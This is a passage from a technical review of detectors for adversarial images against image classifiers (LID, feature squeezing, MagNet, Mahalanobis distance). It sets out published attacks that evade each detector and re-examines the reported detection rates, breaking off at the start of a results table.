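Ma and colleagues say their main goal is to characterise adversarial images, and they do not present LID as a defence. They ran the attacks with default settings and left attack confidence to future work. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this but tested the detector anyway, because readers would naturally wonder whether it could serve as a defence. They also ask whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial images or a by-product of certain attacks. Their results suggest it is a by-product, because their own adversarial images fooled the classifier and had LID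 values that the detector classified as normal.

A defender might reply that a detector can only learn what it sees, and that training it on high-confidence images would fix the problem. Lu and colleagues tested this. They used Ma and colleagues' classifiers, took 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset, and trained a separate detector for each value of the confidence setting $\kappa$. They then trained one on all five values together. These are the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10:

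| $\kappa$ of the test images | AUC, trained on the same $\kappa$ | Detected | AUC, trained on all five | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 82.0% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 82.1% | 41.7% |

Even when trained on the same confidence it was tested on, the detector missed more than half of the adversarial images at $\kappa = 20$ and above. Training on all five confidence levels made detection much worse at $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 10$, and made little difference at the higher values. A likely reason is that logistic regression weighs each layer's LID in only one direction, so it can't learn to flag both unusually high and fairly ordinary values.

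Lu and colleagues give no false positive rates for their detection rates, so the AUCs are better evidence. The training data probably also had two negatives for every adversarial image, as in Ma and colleagues' recipe, which makes logistic regression less likely to classify an image as adversarial. On MNIST the AUC was only 89.2% even at $\kappa = 0$, ten points below Ma and colleagues' figure for the same attack, while on CIFAR-10 the two teams' results agree closely.

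Lu and colleagues also tried the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds an $L_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At $\kappa = 0$ on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on this attack caught 43% of the adversarial images under one rule for selecting the attack's final image and 65% under another.

### Images made on another network

In their second experiment, Lu and colleagues made the images on a different network. The detection rates look terrible, with only 1% of Carlini-Wagner images detected on CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 0$. But the classifier still labelled 96.3% of those images correctly, so there was little for a detector to catch. The useful number is the share of images that get the wrong label and also pass the detector, which follows from the rates they report:

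| Attack at $\kappa = 40$ | Dataset | Wrong label, no detector | Wrong label and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | MNIST | 94.8% | 61.4% |
| Elastic-net | MNIST | 98.2% | 68.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Elastic-net | CIFAR-10 | 30.7% | 19.4% |

In all four cases, the detector missed roughly two thirds of the images that fooled the classifier, although it had been trained on the same attack at the same confidence on the target network. On MNIST, an attacker without access to the classifier could therefore usually get past both the classifier and the detector.

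### Why confidence matters so much

An idealised calculation suggests an explanation. It uses the softmax layer, where Ma and colleagues found the clearest separation on CIFAR-10. Suppose the batch holds ten images of each class and the classifier is nearly certain about all of them. A clean image then has ten neighbours of its own class at a distance of about 0.01 and ten from other classes at about 1.41, which gives an estimated LID of 0.40.

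If an attack stops exactly on the boundary between two classes, the classifier gives each class a probability of one half. The adversarial image is then about 0.71 away from all twenty images of those classes, so the distance ratios are all close to 1 and the LID estimate is very large. If the attack continues until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability close to 1, the image joins that class's cluster and its LID drops back to about 0.40.

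This would explain why the detector does so well on the optimisation attack at $\kappa = 0$, which is designed to stop almost exactly on the boundary. The detector does much worse on BIM-A, which moves in fixed steps and so usually ends some way past the boundary.

The softmax layer can't fully explain the detector's results, because the network also classifies BIM-B images with high confidence, and the detector still has an AUC of 99.78% on them. Their average $L_2$ distortion is 3.39, nine times the optimisation attack's, and such large changes probably leave traces in other layers. Athalye and colleagues' images were also classified with high confidence, but their limit of 0.015 per pixel kept the $L_2$ distortion to at most 0.83. The detector seems to fail when an attack combines high confidence with small distortion.

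### multiLID

*Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) first re-tested the original detector on larger networks. The table shows the detector's AUCs on wide residual networks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary.

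| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.5% | 100.0% | 89.1% |
| Basic iterative | 96.9% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| AutoAttack | 96.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| DeepFool | 94.7% | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 91.2% | 56.3% | 62.0% |

With more classes, the detector is nearly useless against the two attacks that minimise distortion. The batch size may be the cause. A batch of 100 holds about one image per class on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it usually holds none from the class of the image under test. Clean images then have no cluster of close neighbours, so their LID no longer distinguishes them from adversarial images. Ten images per class on ImageNet would require a batch of 10,000. The re-test used batches of 100 throughout, so this explanation is untested.

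Lorenz and colleagues give other reasons for the weak results. The estimate's standard error is about the dimension divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so with 20 neighbours an LID of 10 is uncertain by about 2.2, and the error grows with the dimension. Averaging the logarithms also loses information. Neighbours at distances 0.375, 4, 4 and 4 give an LID of 1.69, the same as neighbours at 1, 2, 3 and 4, although the first image has one very close neighbour and three distant ones.

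Their detector, multiLID, keeps the logarithms separate:

$$\mathrm{multiLID}(x)_i = -\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}$$

The neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 become the list 1.39, 0.69, 0.29 and 0, and those at distances 0.375, 4, 4 and 4 become 2.37, 0, 0 and 0. With 20 neighbours at each of 13 layers, every image gets 260 numbers. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, replaces the logistic regression so that the detector can combine these numbers in non-linear ways.

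The reported AUC is 100.0% in all 30 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Each detector was trained on the same attack and settings it was tested on, and had to separate attacked images only from clean ones, not from noisy copies. Lorenz and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, and they say the detector still needs to be tested against attackers who disguise their images.

Their transfer tests are more informative. They trained a detector on each of the six attacks and tested it on the other five, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the average accuracies with a random forest:

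| Features | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LID | 77.1% | 60.9% |
| multiLID | 77.9% | 61.8% |

Keeping the distances separate gives perfect scores on the attack used in training but almost no advantage on other attacks. The separate distances seem to help the random forest recognise the signature of a particular attack. On ImageNet, a multiLID detector trained on the fast gradient sign method was right 50.5% of the time on the Carlini-Wagner attack.

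A detector can rank images correctly but still misclassify many of them if its threshold is in the wrong place. One trained on Carlini-Wagner images from ImageNet had an AUC of 100.0% on the basic iterative method but an accuracy of 53.2%. It ranked the adversarial images above the clean ones, but nearly all the images fell on the same side of its threshold. A defender who has never seen the attack cannot know where to set the threshold.

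A later paper, *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023), applied multiLID to generated images. Its authors later retracted it, according to *GLID* (2026), which uses intrinsic dimension to find forged faces. The retraction concerns a different task, and Lorenz and colleagues posted a revised version of the adversarial-image paper in March 2024. Still, the two papers use the same features, and a perfect score in all 30 tests is unusual enough that a defender should rerun the code before relying on it.

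### Intrinsic dimension of gradients

Researchers still use LID as a baseline. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares its own detector with LID and the Mahalanobis detector on adversarial images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The new detector matched or beat both on simpler tests, such as the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods on CIFAR-10, but it needs further work in harder settings.

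Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, estimate intrinsic dimension from gradients instead of activations. For each image, they compute how the classifier's loss would change with each weight in its last layer or layers. This gives one long vector per image, and they estimate the intrinsic dimension of a set of these vectors. They expect adversarial images to have a lower dimension than clean ones, whereas the LID method expects a higher one. They reason that adversarial images lie in narrow dips of the loss, where the gradients can point in fewer directions.

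To test a batch, the detector compares the batch's dimension with that of a trusted clean set. In a simulation with one honest client and four that each used a different attack, this was more than 95% accurate on SVHN. To test a single image, the detector adds the image's gradient to a set of gradients from clean images (50 in the SVHN experiment) and checks whether the dimension of the whole set changes too much. Razmjoo and colleagues report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 for attacks including Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

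Their formula for the gradient uses the image's true label. That makes sense for the batch test, where clients send labelled training data. But a defender classifying an unknown image doesn't have its true label, and one who did could compare it with the classifier's answer. With the true label, the gradient in the last layer is also large whenever the classifier is confidently wrong, for whatever reason. Anyone who wants to use the single-image test should therefore check that it still works with the predicted label.

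## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

Unlike the LID detector, feature squeezing needs only clean images, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. Xu and colleagues run the classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it, and reject the image if the prediction on any copy is very different. (Dropout uncertainty also compares predictions, but it varies the network instead of the image.)

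Feature squeezing is based on the idea that images carry more detail than a classifier needs. A greyscale pixel can take 256 values, but people can read a digit in pure black and white. An attacker can alter the extra detail to change the classifier's prediction. A squeezer removes some of this detail by mapping many slightly different images to the same one. The comparison works only if squeezing undoes the effect of an attack and hardly changes the prediction on a clean image.

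### Three squeezers

**Bit-depth reduction.** This squeezer rounds each pixel value $v$, between 0 and 1, to one of $2^i$ evenly spaced levels:

$$v' = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}$$

At 4 bits, the squeezer multiplies each pixel value by 15, rounds the result, and divides by 15. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 7.8, then 8, then 0.533. A pixel of 0.53 also ends up at 0.533, so their difference disappears. But a rounding boundary lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so they become 0.467 and 0.533, and their difference grows from 0.02 to 0.067.

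For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, these effects cancel out on average. A change of 0.01 crosses a rounding boundary 15% of the time and becomes 0.067 when it does, so the average change is still 0.01. On colour photographs, rounding to 4 bits therefore breaks up an attack's pattern more than it reduces the attack's size. MNIST is different because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Rounding to 1 bit turns values below 0.5 black and values above it white, so a change of 0.3 has no effect on a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8.

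The **median smoothing** squeezer slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. With a 2×2 window, Xu and colleagues use the pixel and its neighbours above, to the left and to the upper left. The squeezer takes the larger of the two middle values. If an attack turns one pixel white in a grey area, the window might hold 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and the white pixel becomes 0.3. Median smoothing removes isolated specks like this one but keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp. Where the window extends past the image border, the squeezer fills it by mirroring the pixels inside.

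**Non-local means** searches a larger area for patches similar to the small one around a pixel, then replaces the pixel with an average that gives more weight to closer matches. This tends to cancel out noise that averages zero. The setting "11-3-4" means a search area of 11×11 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels and a filter strength of 4. Xu and colleagues don't use it on MNIST because similar patches are hard to find in a digit.

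### The score and its threshold

The score is the $L_1$ distance between the class probabilities $g$ for the image and for its squeezed copy:

$$s(x) = \|g(x) - g(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1$$

If the predictions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier assigns probability 1 to a different class each time.

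Different squeezers suit different attacks, so the joint detector applies several and takes the highest score. If rounding gives 0.1, median smoothing 1.4 and non-local means 0.2, the joint score is 1.4. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images from a training set, so that at most 5% of them exceed it. However, they chose the combination of squeezers that detected their test attacks best.

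The highest score may also come from the squeezer that damages a clean image most, which raises the threshold. The thresholds are 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, 2×2 median smoothing turns at least 5.5% of clean images from correctly classified to misclassified, so the threshold must be high enough to accept some images whose label changes.

Such a high threshold makes evasion easier. If the classifier is certain of the wrong label on the original image, the detector accepts the image as long as the classifier still assigns that label a probability above 43% on the squeezed copies. On MNIST, that probability would have to exceed 99.8%.

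The detector can also miss an image right on the decision boundary. If the classifier gives the wrong and the right label a probability of 0.5 each, and squeezing raises the right label's probability to 1, the predictions (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) differ by only 1.0. That is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the image passes. Xu and colleagues raised the confidence of their attacks because they expected the defender to reject low-confidence images easily, but their detector doesn't include the separate confidence check this would need. On ImageNet such a check would also reject many clean images, since their classifier's average confidence on them is only 75%.

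### Which squeezer undoes which attack

Xu and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and measured how often the classifier gave the right label after squeezing. These are the results for CIFAR-10, where the saliency-map and Carlini-Wagner attacks targeted the next class in the list:

| Squeezer | Fast gradient sign | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ | Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ | Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ | Saliency map | Clean images |
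|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.84% |
| 4 bits | 21% | 29% | 84% | 69% | 7% | 23% | 93.11% |
| 2×2 median | 38% | 56% | 87% | 84% | 88% | 84% | 89.29% |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | 27% | 46% | 84% | 80% | 11% | 44% | 91.18% |

Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. The $L_0$ attack changed only 2% of the pixels but changed at least one of them by 0.65 on average, which is about ten steps at 4 bits. Median smoothing removes such specks. The difference between attacks is even larger on MNIST, where rounding to 1 bit restored the right label on every image from the $L_\infty$ attack and on none from the $L_0$ attack.

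Median smoothing is the best of the three on nearly every CIFAR-10 attack, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points. On ImageNet it lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, from 69.7% to 65.4%. The detector avoids this loss because it keeps the label from the original image and uses the squeezed copies only to decide whether to reject the image. However, it rejects some clean images and needs one extra run of the classifier for each squeezer.

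Using a squeezed image's predicted label directly is also risky. An attacker facing the 1-bit squeezer can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. People see a plain grey square, but rounding turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. The joint detector should catch this, because the predictions before and after rounding would differ.

Squeezing changes the image and adversarial training changes the network, so the two can be combined. On MNIST, with each pixel changed by at most 0.4, accuracy under a static attack was 14.84% with adversarial training alone, 87.60% with the 1-bit squeezer alone, and 94.21% with both. Adversarial training alone probably did so badly because it had used images with a limit of 0.3.

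### Detection rates

| Dataset | Squeezers in the joint detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The true positive rates cover only images that fooled the classifier. The detector also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attempts, which could help a defender notice an attacker early. On ImageNet, the false positive rate was well above the 5% target.

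Combining squeezers helps most on MNIST, where the best single squeezer detects 90.3%. On CIFAR-10, 2×2 median smoothing alone detects 83.6%, and the other two squeezers add less than one point. Their scores must reach the same threshold of 1.14 to have any effect, although rounding to 5 bits would need only 0.33 on its own. Xu and colleagues suggest giving each squeezer its own threshold but did not try it.

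An earlier test shows how much the classifier matters. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used only 2×2 median smoothing against Carlini-Wagner attacks with default settings. Smoothing cut the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100% to below 6% on both datasets. They point out that the attacks are easy to undo because the changes to the image are as small as possible. As a detector, however, smoothing had an AUC of only 87.1% on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 0.74, it caught 95% of adversarial images but rejected 20% of clean ones.

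They blame the classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of clean images and gave unstable predictions on many of them. The DenseNet in the later test was right 94.8% of the time. Kernel density, by contrast, seemed to work better on weaker classifiers.

### The attacks it missed

The overall rates hide large differences between attacks. On the colour datasets, the joint detector caught nearly all targeted Carlini-Wagner images but did poorly on the oldest and simplest attacks:

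| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, untargeted | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative, untargeted | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Saliency map, targeted | 83.7% to 88.5% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, all versions, targeted | 98.1% to 100% | 91.5% to 100% |

Each rate is based on roughly 50 images, so small differences mean little. Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods make larger changes than their squeezers can undo. That may be true of the fast gradient sign method, but their measurements don't support it for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, the basic iterative images had an average $L_2$ distortion of 0.37 and an $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.008. The Carlini-Wagner $L_\infty$ images were more distorted by both measures, with values of at least 0.45 and 0.012, yet the detector caught at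 least 98% of them.

Targeting may explain more of the difference. The three untargeted attacks have the three lowest detection rates on both datasets. An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, often that of a similar-looking class, and the classifier may well give a simplified copy of the image the same label. For example, it could still mistake a dog for a cat after smoothing. A targeted attack has to produce a fixed label that may have nothing to do with the picture.

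Sharma and Chen (2018) provide a cleaner comparison in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*. They ran targeted and untargeted Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, with the confidence setting $\kappa = 10$ that Xu and colleagues had used. The joint detector missed 32% of the untargeted attacks but none of the targeted ones. The untargeted images were also less distorted, at 0.27 compared with 0.37 or more. So the tests with targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks probably made the detector look better than it is.

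### An attack on the first version

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of how it worked. That version compared the predictions for the original image, the rounded copy and the smoothed copy, and took the largest $L_1$ distance between any two of them. Its threshold on MNIST was 0.3076.

He and colleagues first attacked each squeezer separately. Median smoothing was easy to attack because they could build the filter into the network and follow gradients through it. Rounding has no useful gradient, since a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. They therefore ran the attack on the classifier without rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They restarted the search several times from randomly altered copies of the image and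 kept the successful adversarial image with the least distortion.

| Defence, with the attacker aware of it | MNIST, average $L_2$ | CIFAR-10, average $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing (3×3 on MNIST, 2×2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Joint detector, rounding and 2×2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

All these attacks succeeded on every image. Median smoothing, the best squeezer against static attacks on CIFAR-10, gave no protection. Larger windows made the attack easier on MNIST, where a 5×5 median reduced the required distortion to 0.61.

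He and colleagues attacked the joint detector by following the gradients for each image and its smoothed copy together, keeping only images whose score was below the threshold. They had no threshold for CIFAR-10, but their adversarial images scored 0.168 on average and the clean originals 0.225. Any threshold that accepts most clean images would therefore accept most of the adversarial ones.

The CIFAR-10 figures for rounding and for the joint detector look inconsistent, because the joint detector's figure is lower. An image that passes the joint detector has to fool the classifier after rounding and meet further conditions, so it can't need less distortion than an image that only has to fool the classifier after rounding. The attack on rounding alone must have missed much smaller changes that would have worked. All the distortions in the table are upper limits on what an attacker needs,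 and the ones that involve rounding may be far too high.

He and colleagues describe the changes as small on both datasets and as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, even at a distortion of 0.945. Calling them small is harder to accept on MNIST, where the joint attack needed a distortion of 4.76, well above the level at which Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density became noticeable.

### The reply

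Xu and colleagues responded in the 2018 conference version of their paper by running the attack code from He and colleagues against their own MNIST classifier and their newer detector, whose threshold of 0.0029 is a hundred times stricter. The untargeted attack now succeeded on 68% of digits instead of 100%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class and on 24% when it was the least likely class. Each digit took about 20 seconds, about 60 times longer than with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack.

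They also argue that the success rates mean little without a limit on distortion, since many of the successful images looked unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, the untargeted attack succeeded 1% of the time and the targeted attacks never succeeded.

That last result probably overstates the protection. If they clipped finished images, as their description suggests, they broke an attack that had relied on changes of about 0.8. An attacker working under that limit would include it in the search. Still, some of the protection at 0.3 is probably real on MNIST, because a change of that size can't move a nearly black or nearly white pixel across the 1-bit cutoff. An $L_\infty$ limit also suits this squeezer especially well. The successful untargeted images had an average $L_2$ distortion of 2.80, less than He and colleagues had needed.

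Xu and colleagues then made the 1-bit cutoff random, drawing it from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. An attacker who prepares for a cutoff of exactly 0.5 did much worse. One who optimises against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together recovered much of the lost ground, at the cost of more visible changes:

| Attack on MNIST | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker prepares for three cutoffs |
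|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

For the least likely class, the better attack on the randomised detector succeeded more often than the original attack on the fixed one. Randomising the cutoff shouldn't make the detector weaker, so the original attack's 24% success rate is probably low because the attack was weak.

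The reply covers only MNIST, because Xu and colleagues had no version of non-local means that the attack could use. It doesn't address the CIFAR-10 results, where the detector's threshold is far more lenient.

### Raising the confidence

Sharma and Chen showed that an attacker doesn't need to know about the detector. They used the same pre-trained classifiers and thresholds as the conference version, and attacked only the classifier. They strengthened the attacks by raising $\kappa$ for Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net and the per-pixel limit for the basic iterative method. The table gives their results for untargeted attacks, where success means the image fools the classifier and passes the joint detector.

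| Dataset | Attack | $\kappa$ | Success | Average $L_2$ | Average $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 10 | 24% | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net | 30 | 95% | 3.26 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | – | 100% | 10.17 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
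| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net | 50 | 94% | 1.55 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative | – | 100% | 1.83 | 0.07 |

The targeted attacks reached similar success rates at the highest settings. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 50$ succeeded 98% of the time when targeting the next class and 94% when targeting the least likely one, with distortions of 1.95 and 2.13.

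The elastic-net attack does better on MNIST at low confidence, probably because of the 1-bit squeezer. The attack's $L_1$ penalty favours large changes to a few pixels, and a large change is more likely to cross the cutoff and survive rounding. Median smoothing should remove isolated changes, but a 2×2 window that takes the larger of its two middle values gives a bright output whenever at least two of its pixels are bright.

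Sharma and Chen say their elastic-net images have minimal visual distortion even at high confidence, though the changes are more visible in targeted attacks. Their basic iterative images look nearly unchanged on CIFAR-10 but clearly distorted on MNIST. "Minimal" generally understates the distortion of the MNIST digits. An $L_\infty$ distortion of 0.96 means that some pixels go almost from black to white, so a viewer can read the digit but is likely to see specks. The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging for the detector, because an untargeted attack with $\kappa = 30$ evaded it 78% of the time at an $L_2$ distortion of 0.71, less than the 0.945 that He and colleagues considered imperceptible.

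Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks, but at confidence settings that looked strong and were still too low for the attacks to survive squeezing. A defender who reruns their test should raise the confidence setting $\kappa$ beyond 10, until the images are visibly altered.

### Mean blur

In 2016, Li and Li had already found that a small averaging filter restores the right label on many adversarial images. A 3×3 filter replaces each pixel with the mean of itself and its eight neighbours. When Carlini and Wagner re-tested this blurring, it stopped 80% of low-confidence images made with their own attack from fooling the classifier. High-confidence images could still fool the classifier after blurring, but needed three times the distortion.

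Averaging nine pixels is the same as a convolution with nine weights of 1/9, so a classifier that blurs its input is an ordinary network with one more layer. Carlini and Wagner attacked that longer network directly, and the average distortion they needed did not increase.

This result applies to a classifier that receives only the blurred image. A squeezing detector also runs the classifier on the original, so the attacker has to fool it on both. But nothing suggests this would be hard, since blurring is differentiable everywhere and a high-confidence attack often fools the classifier on both images even when it wasn't designed to.

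### MagNet: learning the simplification

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, replace fixed filters with autoencoders trained only on clean images. Because an autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary images, they expect it to pull an adversarial image back towards the manifold of clean ones. MagNet uses it in three ways:

- One detector rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction.
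- Another compares the classifier's predictions on the image and on the reconstruction, much as feature squeezing does. It measures the gap by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
- A "reformer" passes every accepted image through an autoencoder before the classifier labels it, to remove changes too small for the detectors.

Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing, their own detector, with MagNet at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, MagNet caught 95.6% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.8%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, MagNet caught 50.5% and feature squeezing caught 61.9%. Feature squeezing had caught 84.5% on CIFAR-10 when it could reject nearly 5% of clean images, so a defender who can't tolerate that many false alarms should expect to miss many more attacks.

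Meng and Chen accept that MagNet fails against a white-box attacker. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on their reformer, all the resulting images fooled it. They instead try to defend against an attacker who doesn't know the autoencoders' parameters. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each image, so the attacker has to fool all of them. Meng and Chen report that this raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images from 0% to 80%.

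Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, got round this by training 32 autoencoders of their own. With $R_j$ for the reformers, $D_j$ for the detectors' scores and $\tau_j$ for their thresholds, they solved

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

The first sum pushes the classifier towards the wrong label on every reconstruction, and the second keeps every detector from flagging the image. The attackers set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, while the real defender rejects 0.1%, so an image that passed the attackers' detectors had some margin against the defender's.

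The images then fooled the real defence, whose autoencoders the attackers had never seen, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average $L_2$ distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection because autoencoders trained on similar data respond similarly to the same image. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack and expect that tuning it would lower the distortion.

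They also attacked APE-GAN, which replaces the autoencoder with a generator trained to make adversarial images look clean. The attack always succeeded. The generator increased the adversarial images' average distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and made faint lines more visible.

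## Mahalanobis distance and log-odds under noise: two detectors of 2018 and 2019

Squeezing detectors run the classifier on altered copies of an image. In 2018, Lee and colleagues returned to the hidden layers, measuring how far an image's activations lie from those of the nearest class. They wanted one score that would flag any unusual input, including adversarial images and photographs of things the classifier was not trained to recognize.

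### Distance to the nearest class

The detector averages each channel of a layer over all positions in the image, which gives a list of numbers $f(x)$, one per channel. From the training images, the defender computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how images scatter around the mean of their own class. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

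$$d(x) = \min_c\; (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose a layer has two channels that vary independently, with variances 4 and 0.01. An image that differs from the class mean by 2 in the first channel has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one that differs by 0.5 in the second channel has a squared distance of 0.5²/0.01 = 25. By Euclidean distance, which kernel density and LID use, the first image is four times as far from the mean as the second.

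This is the whitening step of Hendrycks and Gimpel's pixel detector, carried into feature space. If $u_i$ are the principal components of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them, the same score is

$$d(x) = \min_c \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i^\top (f(x)-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from a class mean and uses all the principal components, whereas the pixel detector measures distance from the mean of all images and uses only the last components.

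The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same size, shape and orientation, whereas kernel density makes no assumption about the shape of a class. The Mahalanobis score can therefore treat the gap between two clusters of a class as typical, as kernel density can with a very large bandwidth. But it does not require the defender to choose a bandwidth or keep the training images after computing the means and the covariance.

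Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with a known result. If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities are exactly a softmax with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. Ordinary classifiers put a softmax on their last hidden layer, so the features there might be Gaussian too. But the result doesn't imply that a classifier with a softmax has Gaussian features, and it doesn't cover earlier layers.

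They also tried classifying images by the nearest class mean. This was right 94.13% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, compared with 93.61% for the softmax, and 74.01% of the time on CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, compared with 77.64% for the softmax. So the means are in sensible places, but accuracy is poor evidence of how far clean images scatter around them, which a detector's threshold depends on.

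The class means matter little for detecting attacks. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, the original score had an AUC of 84.9% on Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10 with a DenseNet. A version with one mean for all classes, restricted to the 10th to 512th principal components, still reached 83.9%. Those components are nearly useless for classification, so most of the detector's power seems to come from directions the classifier hardly uses. Li and Li had abandoned a detector of this kind because they expected an informed attacker to evade it.

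### From distances to a detector

Before scoring an image, the detector changes it slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class:

$$\hat x = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x d(x)\big)$$

The detector first applies a fast gradient sign step to the image, lowering the Mahalanobis distance instead of raising the classifier's loss. Presumably this helps because it reduces the distance more for clean images than for unusual ones. The detector then computes the distance at the end of every block of the network, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each block. Lee and colleagues trained the regression on clean, noisy and adversarial versions of a tenth of the test images, and tuned the step size $\epsilon$ on the same images.

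They tested each addition by giving a CIFAR-10 classifier photographs of house numbers, with the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The last layer's distance alone detected 54.5% of the house numbers. Adding the pixel step raised this to 92.3%, adding the other layers raised it to 91.5%, and adding both raised it to 96.4%. These figures don't measure how much either addition helps against adversarial images.

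### Results beside density and LID

The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. "Density" is kernel density combined with the classifier's highest class probability. In the last three columns, each detector was trained only on fast gradient sign images.

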